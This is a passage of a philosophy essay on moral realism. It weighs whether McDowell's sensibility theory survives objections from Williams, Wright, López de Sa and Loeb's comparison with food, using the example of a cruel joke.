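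They could keep the second premise if they counted a sensibility as part of being informed or rational. If they say that Carl lacks information because he hasn't found out that the joke was cruel, then being fully informed includes knowing the moral facts, and agents who know all the moral facts will of course agree about them. Believers in any kind of fact, even astrological facts, could promise the same agreement. A less empty version requires a fully informed agent to have felt what other people feel. But if a drug made Carl indignant for an afternoon, he would still need to know whether the joke deserved indignation.

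McDowell comes closer to counting a sensibility as part of rationality. *Response to Dan López de Sa* (McDowell 2006) describes the ability to recognise values as "rational responsiveness", and says that reason has to connect a valuable thing with our response to it. This fits ordinary speech, since we call people unreasonable for ignoring obvious reasons as well as for bad logic. But the later minds who are horrified by secrecy could describe their sensibility in the same way and call Ruth unreasonable about surprise parties. Unless there is a single correct sensibility for all rational beings, which McDowell hasn't shown, the second premise would mean only that agents who are rational in the same way will agree. It seems clearer to reject the premise.

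Other realists can also reject the requirement that rational agents converge. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, notes that many people accept that scientists who start from different places and make no mistakes might end up with incompatible theories and no rational way to choose between them. In ethics, Sharon Street has imagined communities whose evaluative words pick out different properties, with no standard independent of both groups' attitudes for judging whose "good" is better. Timothy Williamson, quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), asks in reply how this shows that the two groups aren't both stating mind-independent truths. So even a robust realist doesn't have to expect everyone to end up with the same moral concepts.

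### The absolute conception of the world

Bernard Williams thought that facts and agreement were specially connected, at least in science. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he says that scientists can hope to converge on a description of the world, and to do so because of how the world is. He called this description the absolute conception of the world. It uses only concepts that any competent investigators could have, whatever their senses and interests. Martians who found their way by sonar could measure the light that grass reflects, but they might have no use for the word "green", so greenness wouldn't appear in the description. The absolute conception should also explain why creatures with a more limited point of view see things as they do, such as why human eyes group certain surfaces together.

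Cruelty, like colour, wouldn't appear in what Bernard Williams called the absolute conception of the world, which describes the world as independently of human perspectives as possible. Williams still thought that people in a close-knit society who never question their thick concepts, such as cruelty, can have knowledge by using them. In his view, an explanation of colour vision helps to show why we can trust our eyes to guide us around the physical world. An explanation of a society's ethical concepts may show how they help its members to live together, but it doesn't show that those members have noticed something that other societies missed. Even if the whole human race came to agree about ethics, Williams didn't think the best explanation would be that the facts had guided people there.

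McDowell accepts part of this. In his lecture on projection, he finds it plausible that the world as natural science describes it contains no moral values and nothing funny. But he denies that this settles what is real, because he sees no reason to think that the only facts are those that would belong to a scientific understanding of the world. He also doubts that we can list the kinds of fact there are and then check which statements match them. He thinks we find out what the facts are by finding out which statements are true, using the best standards we have for the subject. He was arguing against Blackburn, but the point applies to Williams as well.

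The Martians' lack of a concept doesn't show that cruelty exists only in our minds. Brynjarsdóttir similarly argues that even if people can conceive of a property only through certain experiences, it doesn't follow that a thing's having it depends on anybody's mind. But her point leaves open the possibility that the Martians have described the same facts in other words. They could mention the stammer, the imitation, the laughter and the colleague's silence. McDowell has to say that they would still have left out that all this merits indignation. So his reply to Williams works only if merit is a genuine feature of the situation, as he argued using the example of fear.

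### Whether somebody must be at fault

Wright proposes a test for realism that doesn't begin from a list of what the world contains. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, one of the cameras must have been faulty or misused. Realists who think that moral judgements represent facts as photographs represent scenes should say the same about moral disagreements. At least one person must have reached their view badly or be "somehow constitutionally unfit". In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright called this requirement cognitive command. A subject matter meets it if we can know in advance that every disagreement about it involves such a fault, except disagreements due to vagueness.

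Carl says that the joke wasn't cruel, so he and Ruth disagree. A colour-blind man who insists that a red card and a green card match is also wrong, and we can use the test with shuffled cards to show that his eyes are to blame without assuming that either card is red. Ruth has no similar test for Carl, and can fault his sensibility only by relying on moral judgements, some of which he rejects. Wright would call the fault a moral shortcoming, not a cognitive one. He doubts that ethics passes his test, because people disagree about sexual morality, the status of animals, suicide and mercy killing, and he sees no reason to think that every such dispute involves a cognitive mistake.

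The test is difficult to state so that it is neither too easy nor too hard to pass. In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) lists Williamson's objections to his book, including that any subject in which statements can be true or false would pass. If a false belief counts as a fault in itself, then whenever two people contradict each other, one of them has a fault, even if they are arguing about sushi. If we count only faults that we can identify without taking sides, McDowell will say that the test relies on an assumption he rejects, that we must be able to check moral judgements from outside ethics.

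McDowell does allow that two people can disagree without either being to blame. The truth may be beyond the reach of both, or one of them may be unable to see that a good argument is good. But a person, like a camera with a cracked lens, can be faulty without being to blame, so McDowell could say that Carl is blameless and that something is still wrong with him. This would satisfy Wright's requirement in words, but Ruth would still be deciding what counts as a fault.

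The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a common view on which people disagree when they give inconsistent verdicts on the same claim. On this view, an outsider with no concept of cruelty hasn't contradicted Ruth about whether the joke was cruel, so Wright's test doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to the later minds if their moral words express different concepts from ours. Reichardt (2015), in *Disagreement, Cognitive Command, and the Indexicality of Moral Truth*, uses the test against relativists who regard disagreements between cultures as faultless. He thinks they can't coherently separate these from disagreements within a culture. Sensibility theorists also need to separate two kinds of dispute, but they can do it by asking whether the people involved share a concept, whatever their cultures, though this may be hard to decide in practice.

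Wright also asks realists whether moral facts explain anything besides our beliefs about them. Ice on a pond makes people believe that the pond is frozen, but it also drives the goldfish to the bottom, makes a walker slip and brings a thermometer to zero. Wright finds it hard to think of anything that a moral fact explains without somebody first recognising the fact. Colours seem to do better, since a black car gets hotter in the sun than a white one even if nobody sees either, though a physicist might say that the real explanation is how much light the paint absorbs. The joke's cruelty doesn't seem to affect anything except through people who feel or notice it. McDowell never claimed that values are needed to explain events, so this doesn't refute him, but it is another way in which colours resemble ordinary objects more than values do.

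### López de Sa's dilemma

In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, Dan López de Sa (2006) thinks that McDowell can't both be a realist and answer Mackie. He relies on the difference between a rigid formula, which fixes values by our actual responses, and a plain one, which he calls flexible. He also assumes it is a necessary truth about value that, if something is good, we would want it after suitable reflection, leaving aside weakness of will.

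If our actual responses fix what is valuable, then kindness would still be good, as a realist would wish, in a world where everyone's feelings had changed. But people there wouldn't want it even after reflection, so the connection between value and desire isn't necessary. That connection was supposed to explain how values could move us without having the strange power that Mackie described. If values instead change with people's responses, the connection holds in every world, but López de Sa doesn't count such properties as real. He thinks *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny if everyone's sense of humour changed so that nobody could be amused by it.

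López de Sa gives a similar verdict on goodness. He approves of a lie that his friend Santi told him, and he thinks it wouldn't have been good if he had been the kind of person who disapproved of it. He admits that readers who don't share these intuitions won't be refuted by them. The example also makes his view look more plausible than it might otherwise, because he was the one lied to. If he had minded lies more, this one might have hurt him more, and a realist can agree that this would have made it worse. His verdict is much harder to accept in Blackburn's example, where the maltreated animals suffer just as much whatever people feel about them.

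McDowell replies that Mackie was attacking the idea that a value would move anybody who recognised it, except in cases of weakness of will and the like, and not the "crazy idea" that values move people who can't see them. McDowell accepts the rigid formula, but says that "us as we are" must include our capacity to recognise values. A world in which we have lost that capacity is then no exception to the connection between value and desire. He adds that our eyes are only contingently sensitive to differences in wavelength, and nobody thinks this makes colours unreal.

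This gives McDowell a consistent position, but it answers only part of Mackie's argument. Mackie also thought it strange that a fact could have authority over people whatever they wanted. The reply explains what happens to people who recognise a value, but not why the value should have authority over Carl. Robust realists could also use the reply by saying that anyone who really sees that an act is wrong will be moved. If so, it does not show that values depend on a sensibility.

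López de Sa also suggests that accepting disputes that nobody can settle leads to relativism. McDowell answers that he is defending truth itself, not truth for some people. Ruth can be right about the joke even if nothing she could say would convince Carl, because knowing the truth "does not by itself ensure an end to dispute".

### Whether some food is really better

If a joke can be cruel because it merits indignation, perhaps a dinner can be delicious because it merits enjoyment. Loeb's *Gastronomic Realism* (2003) develops this comparison to challenge moral realists in general. Loeb asks whether some foods are simply better than others, apart from being healthier, cheaper or more popular. Most people find it silly to think there are facts about this. Yet Loeb, who doesn't believe in moral facts, shows that several standard defences of moral realism work about as well for food.

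- Moral realists say that we experience wrongness as something outside us. We also experience the pad Thai as good, and sometimes wonder whether we have ordered the best dish.
- They say that disagreement often comes from ignorance or distraction. Loeb reports that his son thought haggis excellent until he found out what was in it.
- They say that moral facts can explain events. Similarly, people might pay high prices at a restaurant because the food is good.
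- They say that we can correct a general moral view by thinking about particular cases. Loeb can try to persuade his son that fish is good by pointing out that salmon and pike are.

The comparison is especially awkward for sensibility theorists, because people train their palates, criticise one another's taste and can't easily explain "delicious" without mentioning enjoyment. Loeb first thought the comparison might reduce moral realism to absurdity, but came to think it wiser to withhold judgement. Moberger (2012) objects that without a positive argument for gastronomic realism, moral realists can ignore the fact that it could be defended in the same way as their own view. He also points out that Loeb defines realism only as the existence of facts that don't depend on our beliefs. A subjectivist could accept realism in this sense, since what people like doesn't depend on what they believe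 about food.

Some people accept the comparison. *Why I believe in objective tastiness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person who wants to eat a car because he likes the taste, though he knows it will be painful, is making a culinary error. This is a poor example, because the pain gives him a reason not to eat the car whatever it tastes like. The post's other case, someone who prefers cereal with water when he knows there is milk in the fridge, is fairer, but many people would just think he has unusual tastes.

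A sensibility theorist can give a better answer by asking how much reasons matter in each case. In the lecture on projection, McDowell says that if everyone came to prefer one flavour of ice cream, we would naturally regard this as a coincidence of tastes, not agreement about a truth. A baby can enjoy mashed banana before it has any idea of deliciousness, so we can explain "tasty" by a simple pleasure that comes before the concept. McDowell thinks amusement and moral responses may not come before their concepts in this way. Some judgements about food are in between. A cook can explain why a sauce hides the flavour of the fish, and a diner who hadn't noticed may come to agree. A sensibility theorist could allow that such judgements are true to the extent that people can support them with reasons of this kind.

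Loeb argues instead that even if some foods really were better, someone who had tried hard to like them and still found them awful would be sensible to eat something else. He adds in a note that moral demands may be different, because they seem to apply to people whatever they prefer. Sensibility theorists need moral demands to be different in this way, but they have trouble explaining why the demands would apply to a being that could never acquire the right sensibility. The comparison with food therefore threatens the authority of moral facts more than their existence.

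### What a robust realist still wants

López de Sa thinks philosophers often define realism so that it is too easy or too hard to be a realist. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord requires only that some moral claims be literally true. A theory on which "good" just means "what we value" would count as realist, since we do value some things. David Brink also requires moral facts to be independent of anyone's beliefs about right and wrong. If we extend his requirement to all responses, it excludes the view that colours are tendencies to look a certain way, which most people regard as a kind of realism about colour. Sensibility theorists can ask why a moral realist has to meet a stricter standard than a realist about colour.

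A robust realist may answer that torturing a prisoner would be wrong even if nobody capable of indignation had ever existed. A sensibility theorist can agree, because the torture would still have merited indignation, just as rocks were red before there were eyes. They would disagree about whether a full explanation of wrongness must mention responses like indignation.

*The Evolutionary Debunker* defends an intermediate view called sentimental realism, which holds that facts about value are fully objective but that the concepts we use to pick them out are essentially tied to emotions. This could satisfy a robust realist and still explain why someone without the emotions would have trouble understanding the concepts. But the view gives up the claim that the properties themselves can't be explained without our responses, and it makes it easier to imagine an outsider discovering the same facts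 with its own concepts.

Wright thinks people can have most of what they want from moral realism without being realists. He offers anti-realists an account of moral truth on which a claim is true if we can justify it and it would stay justified however much more we learned and however carefully we thought. On this account, people can still be wrong about morality, argue about it and make progress. He asks what more a sensible moral realist could want. If the limits of a culture's outlook prevent it from seeing some moral facts, he thinks it is no great comfort to know that those facts exist, especially as the culture could be ours.

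This is very close to McDowell's position, though he allows that the people discussing a disputed question may be unable to reach the truth about it. He calls his aim "anti-anti-realism", according to *Value judgements* (2004), a chapter in a book about his work. The name fits, since he mostly argues that there is no good reason to deny that values are real. He is a realist by the standard that López de Sa uses for colours, but not by a robust realist's standard. Neither verdict depends on whether every rational being would agree.

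### Who should agree, and about what

Agreement can still be evidence of truth if it comes about in the right way. In a lecture published in 1991, Wiggins suggested looking for cases where people come to believe something because there is nothing else for them to think. Someone who understands arithmetic and considers the question will believe that seven and five make twelve, and we can explain why by giving the calculation. Wiggins thought that something similar might be true of the belief that slavery is unjust. If a government persuaded everyone of this by drugging the water, their agreement would be explained by the drug and not by the injustice of slavery, so it would give nobody a reason to share the belief.

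On a sensibility theory, we should expect agreement of Wiggins's kind among people who share a concept, can be moved by the considerations it involves, know the facts of the case and are willing to listen to criticism. They should mostly agree about valuations such as "the joke was cruel", though not necessarily about every one, because even people with the same training face hard cases. The theory makes no firm prediction about practical judgements, such as whether Ruth should have left the table.

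The theory makes a weaker prediction about Carl, since he may come to agree with Ruth only through something like the conversion McDowell describes. Rational beings of any kind should be able to agree about physics, about what happened at the dinner and, with enough study, about what people call cruel. The later minds could agree with us that the joke falls under our concept and the surprise party under theirs. But the theory doesn't predict that they would come to care about cruelty as we do.

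Koons says that theories based on merit lead to relativism only if different sets of reasons are rationally incommensurable (there is no rational way to compare them), and perhaps not even then. Our reasons and those of the later minds might be incommensurable. Wright describes an optimistic picture, on which moral views gradually converge as people refine their standards, and a less optimistic one, on which the standards are local and how far they can spread is only a question for sociologists. A sensibility theorist doesn't have to decide between these pictures in advance.

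If sensibility theorists say that anyone who disagrees must lack the right sensibility, their prediction becomes as empty as the claim that fully informed people agree. To avoid this, they need a way to recognise a trained person without relying on her verdict about the disputed case. They could ask whether she notices cruelty in other cases, changes her mind when somebody points out what she has overlooked, and has listened to the people who got hurt. If many people like that heard the colleague's side of the story and still thought the joke was harmless, Ruth would have good reason to doubt that it was cruel.
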